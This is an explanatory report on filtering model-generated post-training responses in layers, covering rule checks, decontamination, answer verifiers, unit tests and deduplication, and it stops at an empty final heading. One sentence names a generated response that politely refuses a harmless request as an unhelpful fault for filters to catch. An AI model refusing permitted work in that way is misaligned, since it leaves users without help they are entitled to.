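# Filtering model-generated training responses in layers: rule-based checks, deduplication, reward models and LLM judges

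## What is being filtered, and why one filter is not enough

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it on prompts paired with responses so that it answers requests helpfully and safely. In this second phase, called post-training, another language model or an earlier version of the same one now writes the responses for most kinds of prompt. Some of these responses are wrong, unfinished, repetitive or otherwise poor, so developers put them through a series of filters and train on what remains.

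The generator is the model that writes the candidate responses. The response pool is everything it writes for a set of prompts, usually several responses per prompt. A layer is one filtering step that the pool goes through.

### Why developers train on generated responses

The most obvious reason to use model-generated responses is price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of generating and machine-labelling a pair of responses at one to two cents. They estimated that a comparable pair from people would cost about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. They then trained three small open models on data from each source at equal spending, and had an LLM judge compare the results with reference answers. A few hundred dollars of generated data produced most of the available improvement. Human data became competitive on helpfulness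 only at $13,000, and it did not catch up on summarisation at any budget they tried.

The other reason is quality. Lambert argues in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, that strong models now write better responses than most people could supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Lambert finds the case for models more mixed when the task is judging which response is better, and notes that the leading companies still guard their human preference data.

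Buying more generated data eventually stops helping. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the gains flattened well before spending reached $1,000. At that budget, the helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. The researchers suspect that data quality limited the gains, since one small generator produced all the data and one judge labelled it. Training a model on its own output over several rounds can also cause model collapse, in which the model gradually loses rare facts and styles. Lambert associates collapse mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and says deduplication and strong quality filters are among the things that largely prevent it.

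People can't do this filtering by reading because the datasets are too large. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, Lambert says that OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset, has 1.2 million prompts and roughly ten billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### Three uses for what survives

The simplest way to use the kept responses is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them. It raises the probability of each token in a response, given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the model also learns to copy any mistakes the response contains.

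A second use needs preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one labelled as better. Methods such as direct preference optimisation raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese and English models, describes a typical recipe. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had a judge model score them, for most prompts from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They paired the highest-scoring response, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. Because training uses the weaker response too, the filter has to make sure that it really is weaker and that length is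 not the main difference.

Preference pairs are also used to train reward models, which score responses automatically. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, describes collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in which annotators chose between two model responses. The annotators worked in weekly batches because the style of the responses changed with each new version of the chat model, and a reward model that had not been trained on the new style could quickly lose accuracy. When an existing reward model selects the pairs used to train its successor, its errors can pass to the successor.

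One dataset often serves more than one purpose. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned first on the preferred response in each pair and then on the full pairs.

### Four layers and five responses

A rule-based check is a test that ordinary code runs with the same result every time, such as a length limit, a format parser or a unit test. Deduplication removes exact copies and near-duplicates, which differ only slightly from another response in wording or meaning. A reward model is trained on preference pairs, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and gives a response a single number for quality. An LLM judge is a language model prompted with written grading criteria, and it either grades a response or picks the better of two.

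Suppose the prompt is "Why is winter colder than summer? Answer in two or three sentences", and the generator writes five responses.

| Response | Text | Layer that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A: breaks off | The Earth's axis is tilted. In winter your half of the planet leans away from the Sun, so the light arrives at a low | Rule-based check |
| B: good | The Earth's axis is tilted, and in winter your half of the planet leans away from the Sun. Sunlight then arrives at a lower angle and the days are shorter, so the ground receives less heat. | None |
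| C: near-copy of B | Earth's axis is tilted, and in winter your half of the planet leans away from the Sun. The sunlight arrives at a lower angle and days are shorter, so the ground gets less heat. | Deduplication |
| D: fluent but false | The Earth follows an oval path around the Sun. In winter it reaches the far end of that path, and the greater distance weakens the sunlight that warms the ground. | LLM judge |
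| E: correct but badly written | Tilt of axis is why. Because of leaning away the sun is low and low sun is less heat and also the day is short so that is less heat too, which is because of the tilt. | Reward model |

A few lines of code catch A because it does not end in a full stop, but the same code passes the other four. Response D has the right length and a confident tone, but it is wrong, because the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. A reward model that has learned what people tend to prefer may well score D close to B. A judge explicitly told to check the facts is more likely to catch the error, particularly if it has a reference answer to compare against. But a judge that checks only facts will pass E, and any judge that reads one response at a time will pass both B and C.

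In practice, the filters' roles overlap. A reward model would probably mark A down too, and a judge can grade style if prompted to. Still, different filters find different faults. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used one filter that checked answers against their source passage and another that scored quality without the passage. The two rejected largely different responses.

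Cost is a major reason not to rely on one long judge prompt that covers everything. Banerjee and colleagues spent $15.56 on generating their helpfulness data and $1,052.67 on judging it, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. When judging costs so much more than generation, a developer has good reason to remove broken responses with cheap code before the judge reads anything. The developer therefore has to choose the order of the layers as well as the layers themselves.

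### Measuring a filter

Testing whether a layer works requires knowing which responses are good, ideally from gold labels, which people have verified and kept separate from any model-generated labels. The example here is a hypothetical pool of 1,000 responses with gold labels, filtered by one layer.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Bad responses | 180 | 220 | 400 |
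| All responses | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

A layer's pass rate is the share of the responses reaching it that it keeps, here 720 of 1,000, or 72 percent. Precision is the share of kept responses that are good, 540 of 720, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of good responses that the layer keeps, 540 of 600, or 90 percent. Defect recall is the share of bad responses that it rejects, 220 of 400, or 55 percent. Yield is the share of the original pool that remains after every layer. If a second layer keeps 504 of the remaining 720, its pass rate is 70 percent and the pipeline's yield is 50.4 percent.

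Precision depends heavily on the pool. Write g for the share of the pool that is good, r for recall and d for defect recall. Then

precision = g·r / (g·r + (1 − g)·(1 − d)).

With r at 0.90 and d at 0.55, as in the table, filtering raises a pool that is 90 percent good to about 95 percent, but a pool that is 20 percent good to only 33 percent. Precision may therefore fall sharply when a developer moves the same filter from an easy set of prompts to a hard one.

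Published figures often give only part of this information. *DKL* (2026), which presents a method for teaching new knowledge to a chat model, used an LLM judge to clean question-and-answer pairs for a test set and kept only pairs with a perfect score of 10. The judge removed about 71 percent of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, which is its defect recall. Filtering reduced two sets of pairs from 425 to 313 and from 2,269 to 1,554, pass rates of 74 and 68 percent. These pass rates don't show the recall, because a judge that removed many sound pairs could produce the same rates.

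Papers also differ in what they count. *Llama 2* gives a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for a threshold on its safety score, but both count unsafe responses as the thing to find. That recall of 0.55 is a defect recall, and it means that 45 percent of the unsafe responses in the test set scored above the threshold. (Meta used the threshold inside reinforcement learning, to decide when the safety score should replace the helpfulness score.)

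### Judging one response, comparing several

A length limit, a minimum reward score and a judge's pass mark each test a response by itself. Other steps compare responses with one another, so whether a response passes can depend on what else is in the pool.

Best-of-N selection, the common case, generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual sequence. The developer generates completions, ranks them with a reward model, perhaps deduplicates so that one completion remains per prompt, and fine-tunes on the result. The book leaves many of these choices to trial and error. Best-of-N selection keeps 1/N of the responses regardless of their quality. If all N are bad, it keeps a bad one, and if four are excellent, it discards three of them. The minimum score of 6 in the LLM-jp-4 recipe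 guards against keeping a bad response. However, a fixed threshold may keep nothing for a hard prompt, so the training set drifts towards easy prompts.

Deduplication also compares responses, and the measures above don't suit it well. The only problem with C is that it duplicates B. If an earlier layer had removed B by mistake, C would be worth keeping. When gold labels rate each response by itself, C is labeled good and its removal counts as an error, so a fair test of deduplication also needs labels for redundancy.

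### How the layers came together

Early pipelines relied on word overlap. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) started from 175 human-written tasks and had GPT-3 write new instructions, inputs and outputs. A new instruction was kept only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Simple rules removed exact duplicates, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and instructions that were too short or too long. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

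One of the researchers then checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of them, but the output was acceptable in only 58 percent. All parts were valid in 54 percent, which is the precision of the whole pipeline if an example counts as good only when every part is valid. No layer tested whether an output was true. Training GPT-3 on the pipeline's data still raised its score by 33 points on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, so data with low precision can still be useful.

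*SeRL* (2025), a method for training reasoning models from little data, still used an overlap threshold of 0.7, alongside rules for keywords, length and difficulty. This threshold is crude. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that 0.7 discarded about half of the generated instructions and 0.85 about a fifth. In all three systems, the overlap test compared instructions and left the quality of the responses to other means.

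Reward models can filter responses by score. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) traces the practice to best-of-N selection in 2021 and to several groups that in 2023 began fine-tuning on the selected responses, a method known as rejection sampling. The paper's own version drew 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-scoring one per prompt, fine-tuned on those and repeated the process. Meta used a similar method for Llama 2, but the third version, fine-tuned only on samples from the version before it, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best samples from all earlier rounds.

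LLM judges arrived slightly later. Lambert says models became able to grade reliably with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By 2024 Meta, Nvidia and Apple had all adopted generated responses, repeated rounds of training and heavy filtering, according to *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Apple checked mathematics and code by their outcomes, also used LLM judges, and kept only the best completion for each prompt so that every prompt stayed in the data.

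Publications from 2026 describe combining filters as routine. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical stages as deduplication by meaning, removal of text to which a reference model assigns very low probability, rule or format checks, and scoring by a reward model or judge. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026), an overview of training data, describes a funnel in which each stage handles less data with more capable models. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes such a cascade, in which rules first remove near-duplicates, malformed items and items whose recorded answer is an error message, and LLM judges then look for subtler faults, such as a question that gives away its own answer.

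Not every pipeline has all four layers. The LLM-jp-4 developers filtered their fine-tuning data with a format check, a judge that removed questions about the model itself, and a judge that graded accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality from 1 to 5. A response had to score 5 on every criterion. From one set of 50,000 mathematics prompts, the filters kept 27,040 responses when the generator reasoned briefly, 35,774 when it reasoned at medium length and 31,363 at the longest setting.

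## Rule-based checks: format, repetition, language and verifiable answers

Most rule-based checks test only the form of a response: whether it is complete, a reasonable length, in the right language and free of unwanted strings. Others test it against ground truth, such as a reference answer or unit tests. Checks of form often remove about 1% of responses, while checks against ground truth can remove half.

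### Parsing, truncation and length

A pipeline usually starts with a parser, because later checks have to find the answer inside the response. *OffSeeker* (2026), on training research agents, describes a strict parser that requires every message to keep its reasoning inside thinking tags and to write its tool calls inside tool-call tags as valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The pipeline discards an agent's whole run if a single message breaks these rules, or if a tool returned an error or nothing. Network and server faults typically cause these errors, so the pipeline also discards runs in which the agent made no mistake.

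A response is truncated when the generator hits its token limit before finishing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, describes removing empty responses and any that open a thinking tag without closing it. Where there are no tags, code can check whether the response ends with punctuation. This check caught response A in the winter example, but it wrongly rejects answers that end in a formula or a line of code. Truncated responses are sometimes worth regenerating. For one borrowed dataset, Ettinger and colleagues regenerated the unfinished reasoning with a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000, and discarded only what was still incomplete.

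Length limits depend on the task. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accordion-Thinking*, taught a model to summarise its reasoning as it went. They had another model rewrite 10,000 reasoning traces in steps, and kept a rewrite only if it had two to six steps, no step over 6,144 tokens and no summary under 100 tokens. These limits and a check on tags left 3,900 examples. They set the 100-token minimum to encourage informative summaries, but it also rejects a good summary of a step whose result fits in one sentence.

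A single length limit for all prompts is riskier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning data for a model from the Chinese company StepFun, in which mathematics samples average about 14,400 tokens and general samples about 2,500. An upper limit chosen for general chat would remove much of the mathematics.

### Repetition and language

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same words. Rules catch this by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens or words. The thresholds vary widely. Ettinger and colleagues look for sentences or paragraphs that occur at least 10 times, or phrases that occur at least 50 times. *MMFineReason* (2026), on reasoning about images, flags any 50-gram that occurs three times. *ReasonXL* (2026), on a multilingual reasoning dataset, rejects 30 identical tokens in a row. It also rejects texts of 200 tokens or more that a standard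 compression program can shrink 18-fold, since repetitive text compresses well.

A low repetition threshold wrongly rejects a proof that restates a long expression in each of its cases, and rules against repeated short phrases can reject tables, code and songs with a refrain. Repetition rules are still needed when the final answer is checked. Ettinger and colleagues found extreme repetition in about 0.1 percent of responses from one generator, QwQ, and note that such loops occur even in reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

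To keep the model's reasoning in English, the Olmo 3 filter removes any response in which Chinese characters make up 5 percent or more of the text. The code only counts characters in the relevant Unicode range. It therefore rejects correct translations into Chinese and much Japanese writing, which shares many of the characters, but passes English answers that drift into Spanish. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses specialised models to find unnatural mixtures of languages.

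Some rules target a fault of one generator. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on a small reasoning model, describes audits that found some generators promoting nationalistic narratives. The developers filtered out responses matching patterns such as "our nation" and "our party", which would also match a history essay quoting a speech. In *ReasonXL*, the translating model had copied its instructions into a few percent of samples. The developers detected these by looking for a numbered list of at least six items that mentioned both translation and the typesetting system LaTeX. They removed the list and kept the sample if enough text remained, which saved 36,452 German samples; they discarded the other 18,487.

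### Model names, secrets and personal data

A generator may give its own name or training cutoff date in a response, and a model trained on that response can learn to repeat it. Ettinger and colleagues remove mentions of other model developers and of cutoff dates. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that 220 identity prompts among 940,000 examples led Tülu 3, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, to claim at times that other companies' models also came from the institute. Because so few examples can do harm, filters usually reject a response after a single match. But a plain search for names also rejects a correct answer about who made ChatGPT, and "Claude" and "Gemini" match Claude Monet and a constellation. The LLM-jp-4 developers used an LLM judge for this check.

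Rules for personal data also match patterns, and one match is again enough to mask the text or reject the response. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) gives a typical pattern for email addresses, made up of permitted characters, an @ sign, a domain and an ending of two to five letters. This pattern would also match an invented address in a sample letter. The researchers required an international prefix for phone numbers, which greatly reduced false matches. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) also checks the surrounding text, because part numbers and ISBNs resemble phone numbers.

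Detectors of personal data are more accurate when the data has a regular format. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested a detector on medical and legal data. The detector identified emails perfectly, but it flagged many harmless dates and often missed locations. Passwords and access keys are even harder to detect, unless the key has a known prefix. A rule that looks for long random strings will also match harmless file identifiers. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that Presidio, a personal data detector, similarly flagged random sequences as identification or account numbers.

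### Overlap with test sets

Decontamination removes training examples that overlap with the benchmarks used to evaluate the model, because otherwise a high score may reflect only memorization. (Deduplication compares responses with one another.) Ettinger and colleagues remove a training example if it contains at least half of the 8-grams in any test item.

A test question of 30 words has 23 8-grams, so 12 matches are enough. Changing one word in the middle breaks at most eight of them. Changing the 8th, 16th and 24th words breaks all 23, even if the question still means the same thing. The rule also produces false matches on stock phrases and on strings of single mathematical symbols, and the Olmo team wrote exceptions for both. *Step 3.5 Flash* adds an exact match with the digits masked, so that a test problem with new numbers still counts as a copy, but two different problems written from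 one template can also match.

Decontamination methods miss most reworded test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words, then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The best method removed 6.5 percent of the pairs from CodeForces, a programming benchmark. Olmo 3's own method removed 5.8 percent of these and 0.1 percent of the pairs from MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks. Olmo 3's figures are low partly because the Olmo team had already decontaminated the data before the search. Still, Spiesberger and colleagues found verbatim copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in one of the reinforcement learning datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed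 that error.

### How much the rules removed

In the appendix on Olmo 3's reasoning data, Ettinger and colleagues report that each filtering phase removed 0 to 1 percent of most sources. These are some of their figures, including the main exceptions. A dash means the filter did not apply or removed nothing.

| Source | Before | After | Domain-specific | Format | Repetition | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
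| OpenThoughts3, regenerated | 1,200,000 | 1,160,972 | – | 3.22% | <0.01% | 0.04% |
| Persona Precise IF | 224,448 | 223,123 | – | 0.19% | <0.01% | 0.08% |
| OpenAssistant1 | 7,094 | 6,800 | – | 0.08% | – | 3.86% |
| WildChat, new prompts | 74,997 | 36,417 | 48.09% | 1.53% | 0.02% | 1.16% |

WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, and its domain-specific filter removed those marked as unsafe in the dataset's metadata. The appendix also gives a 5.62 percent removal rate for Chinese characters in Aya, a multilingual dataset, but Aya's final count is only 0.3 percent below the original, so the two figures are inconsistent.

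Removal rates are low partly because other developers had already filtered some of these sources. Even a low rate can amount to a lot of text, since a pool of a million responses contains a thousand that loop if the rate is one in a thousand.

*Step 3.5 Flash* applies the same filtering steps in the same order to every domain. Rules first remove endless repetition, harmful content and personal data. Models then remove unnatural language mixing, and decontamination follows. The final dataset has 871,000 samples and 7.23 billion tokens, ranging from general questions and mathematics to long records of agents writing code or searching the web.

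### Matching a known answer

For a problem with a known answer, code extracts the final answer from the response, puts it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. These checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports precision of at least 0.99 and average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. The survey also cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5 percent were correct, so a sample of the rejects is worth reading.

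Many of the reasons checkers reject correct answers are trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four common checkers on the results. The checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 percent. For the default configuration of Hugging Face's math-verify, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Another checker returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of inputs. A pipeline that treats a missing verdict as a wrong answer will discard those responses.

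That same checker accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, and

|10,001 − 10,000| / 10,000 = 0.0001,

so 10,001 passed when the right answer was 10,000. In Xin's tests it accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference reached 10,000.

Real responses don't contain these variations in the same proportions. *TinyV* (2025) finds that correct answers are most often rejected because the response or the reference contains ordinary language. Different units are another problem, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

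The reference answer may be wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or unphysical. A checker with a wrong reference rejects every correct response and keeps only those with the same wrong answer. A reference can also be incomplete, listing only one of several valid answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) started with a dataset of answers marked as wrong and excluded 16.4 percent of it because of incomplete references and failed equivalence checks.

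### Right answers from bad reasoning

Answer matching checks only the final answer, but fine-tuning trains on the whole response. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a question that asks for |x|, where the response finds x = −5 instead of the true value, 5, and still gets the correct final answer. In another case, the response goes through several confused steps and then writes x = 1003 with no justification.

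A filter that keeps every response with a matching answer will also keep lucky guesses, along with whatever reasoning came before them. A lucky guess is more likely when the generator has several attempts. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include at least one correct answer 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸).

How often this happens depends on the generator and on what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 physics solutions from three frontier models and found reasoning errors in 24 of the 154 that had a correct final answer. They counted any step containing a false claim as an error, whether or not it affected the answer. Weaker generators may well do worse.

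### Unit tests and stated constraints

Unit tests run a generated program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. Incorrect programs can pass weak tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), an average of 8.27 percent of incorrect programs passed all the original tests, and adding generated tests cut this to 2.11 percent. But on 134 of 257 problems, the stricter tests also rejected some programs that were known to be correct. Tests from programming competitions seem stronger. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers submitted 216 program fixes that had passed such tests to LeetCode, a programming practice site, and only four failed its full hidden tests.

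Developers often have a model write the tests. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 to write tests for programs from QwQ. Some model-written tests will be wrong. If each test has an independent one in ten chance of rejecting correct programs, a correct program passes four tests only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) required programs to pass one, two, three or four model-written tests. Requiring more passes removed hard problems disproportionately, and the trained model got worse when the requirement exceeded two. Improving the tests helped more than adding tests. One method shows the model writing the tests several candidate programs and asks for tests that at least one of them fails. Accepting programs that passed only 70 percent of the tests also helped when the tests were demanding, but it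 let in too many bad programs when the tests were simple.

Code can also check many instructions in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Ettinger and colleagues wrote prompts with such constraints and kept only the responses that satisfied them. One of their datasets shrank from 286,003 to 135,851. The filters for content and Chinese characters account for less than 2 percent of the reduction, so the constraint checks probably removed most of the rest. Even simple constraints can be awkward to code. For example, a counter that ends a sentence at every full stop finds three sentences in "Dr. Smith paid $3.50."

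### Faults that rules miss

Response D wrongly attributes winter to the Earth's distance from the Sun, but it passes every check of form above. A reference answer would not help much, because winter can be explained correctly in many ways and string matching would reject nearly all of them.

Unhelpful answers can also pass rule-based checks, such as a polite refusal of a harmless request or advice to try something the user has already tried. *JT-DA* (2025), on models for analysing tables, measures the share of words that come from a fixed list of filler to catch empty reasoning. This removes some padding but misses empty answers full of technical terms. Poor judgement is even harder to detect by matching patterns. For example, a response might recommend a common painkiller that is suitable for most people to a user who has mentioned kidney disease.

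After the checks on tool results and format, *OffSeeker* uses a language model to look for such faults: invented search results, false claims that a tool worked, and plausible but unsound reasoning.

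## Deduplication: exact copies, near-copies and repeated ideas

Response C in the winter example is good on its own but adds almost nothing to a training set that already contains B. Only a filter that compares responses with one another can detect this.

### Why generated data repeats itself

A generator that produces many responses tends to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models and compared their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are alike. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Mixing generators adds only limited variety, since responses from different models still averaged between 0.71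 and 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Their data is still repetitive. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 604 of the 750 responses compared time to a river.

Varying the prompts helps only partly. Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a random persona for each conversation, but it still reused a few templates. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the metaphor prompt, for example by asking the model to avoid clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that a labelling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

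### What repetition does in training

Fine-tuning adds up the loss over all examples, so a response that appears six times has six times the influence of one that appears once. Six rewordings of a response have nearly the same effect as six exact copies if the model treats them as the same text.

Whether a translation acts as a duplicate in training depends on how capable the model is. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, computed a gradient for each of 1,000 web documents. The gradient is the direction in which training on a document would move the model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients for an English text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated texts, but they grew more similar as models became more capable.

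Kazdan and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the cost. Suppose that n examples are spread evenly over K distinct meanings, and that ρ is the gradient similarity between two wordings of one meaning. The examples are then worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 10,000 responses that express 2,000 ideas are worth about 6,700 independent responses. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth about 2,900. A more capable model therefore gains less from the same repetitive data.

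Their training results were consistent with this. Limiting the number of unique documents hurt the smallest models only mildly, but the harm grew quickly with model size. These experiments pretrained models of at most 344 million parameters on exact repeats, so the size of the effect may differ in fine-tuning.

### Exact copies: hashing normalised text

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Normalise the text, for example by making it lower-case, standardising its Unicode characters and collapsing repeated spaces.
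2. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the text is the same.
3. Look the hash up in a table of those already seen.
4. Drop the response if its hash is there, and otherwise add the hash to the table.

Hashing finds exact copies in one pass through the pool, without comparing pairs of responses. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing post-training data (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), uses SHA-256, a common hash function.

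Normalisation can erase meaningful differences. Stripping punctuation turns 3.5 into 35, and collapsing spaces can make two Python programs identical if they differ only in indentation. More often, hashing misses near-copies, because changing a single word gives a completely different hash. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared methods on 13,197 prompts from real chatbot users. Exact matching without normalisation marked 5.81 percent as duplicates, while MinHash marked 31.32 percent.

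### Near-copies: MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash compares the n-grams of two texts. As *FOLD* (2026), on deduplicating datasets that keep growing, points out, texts can share most of their n-grams despite edits, reordering or new formatting. The measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of n-grams in both texts divided by the number in either. The result depends heavily on the choice of n-gram. These are the figures for responses B and C in the winter example, in lower case:

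| Unit | In both | In either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 29 | 32 | 0.91 |
| Three characters in a row | 140 | 162 | 0.86 |
| Three words in a row | 23 | 43 | 0.53 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the code would remove C if it compared words or character 3-grams, but not if it compared word 3-grams.

Computing J for every pair is too slow, since a pool of one million responses has about 500 billion pairs. MinHash makes each comparison cheaper, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of the comparisons:

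1. Turn each response into a set of n-grams.
2. Apply, say, 128 different hash functions to every n-gram in the set, and keep the smallest value that each function produces. These 128 values are the response's signature.
3. Cut the signature into b bands of r values each.
4. Treat two responses as a candidate pair if all r values agree in at least one band.
5. Compare the candidate pairs properly, and remove a response if the similarity exceeds the threshold.

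The method works because, for any one hash function, every n-gram in the union of the two sets is equally likely to produce the smallest value. The two responses get the same smallest value only if the n-gram that produces it is in both sets, which happens with probability J. The share of matching values in two signatures therefore estimates J. With 128 values and a true similarity of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.03.

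Write s for the similarity of a pair. A given band matches with probability s^r, and no band matches with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 16 bands of 8 values:

| Similarity s | Probability of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.99 |

The curve is steepest near (1/b)^(1/r), here about 0.71. Dissimilar pairs that become candidates only add processing time, because step 5 rules them out as duplicates. A similar pair that never becomes a candidate stays in the data, so the steep part of the curve should lie well below the threshold. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), on adapting a language model to manufacturing texts, used 20 bands of 20 values. With those settings, a pair with a similarity of 0.85 has only about a 55 percent chance of becoming a candidate.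 CuratorKIT picks the bands automatically from the threshold.

### Repeated ideas: embedding similarity

MinHash misses a response that makes the same point in fresh words. It can also remove too much. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, rejected MinHash because its generated prompts often followed one template and differed only in a critical detail. Comparing embeddings instead takes these steps:

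1. Run each response through an encoder, a model that turns text into an embedding.
2. Group the embeddings, or build an index that finds the nearest neighbours of each one, to avoid comparing every pair.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of neighbouring embeddings u and v, which is u·v / (|u||v|).
4. Remove one response from each pair above the threshold.

Grouping can put two duplicates in different groups, where a check within each group misses them. *Fine-T2I* describes splitting the prompts into 128 groups, removing duplicates within each, and then making a second pass across groups to catch the rest. CuratorKIT saves its index to disk, so a response accepted in one run also blocks its near-copies in later runs.

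Encoders also have a maximum input length, so an encoder may read only the beginning of a long reasoning trace. Two solutions that differ only after that point will look identical. *ManufactuBERT* describes splitting long documents into 512-token chunks and averaging the chunks' embeddings. This covers the whole text, but a difference confined to one chunk has little effect on the average.

Even with a good encoder, similarity is only a rough guide to whether two responses share an idea. To count the river metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label each response by what it compared time to. A developer could use such labels to cap the number of responses per idea, but this would require a model call for each response.

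### What to compare

For fine-tuning data, CuratorKIT's exact matching hashes the prompt and response together. For preference data, it hashes the prompt with both responses, so it removes a pair only if all three match those of another pair.

Including the prompt in the comparison can make different responses look like near-duplicates. Suppose a prompt contains a long article that yields 600 distinct n-grams, and two summaries of it add 50 each, with none in common. The Jaccard similarity of the two examples is 600/700, or 0.86. When several responses answer one prompt, the code should compare only the responses.

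When deduplicating across prompts, the code should compare the prompts as well as the responses. "Paris" and "42" are correct answers to many questions, and a filter that compared only responses would keep one copy of each and discard good examples. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared only the instructions, because its method generated new responses later. Removing similar instructions and using an LLM to filter out unclear or contradictory ones reduced the set from 341,000 to 210,000.

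Best-of-N selection leaves only one response per prompt, so the remaining duplicates come from similar prompts. If the developer keeps several responses per prompt, they also need to be compared with each other, using a different threshold. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, responses to different prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Responses to the same prompt with different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore strict across unrelated prompts, but within a prompt it would often treat different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, as duplicates.

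### Which copy to keep

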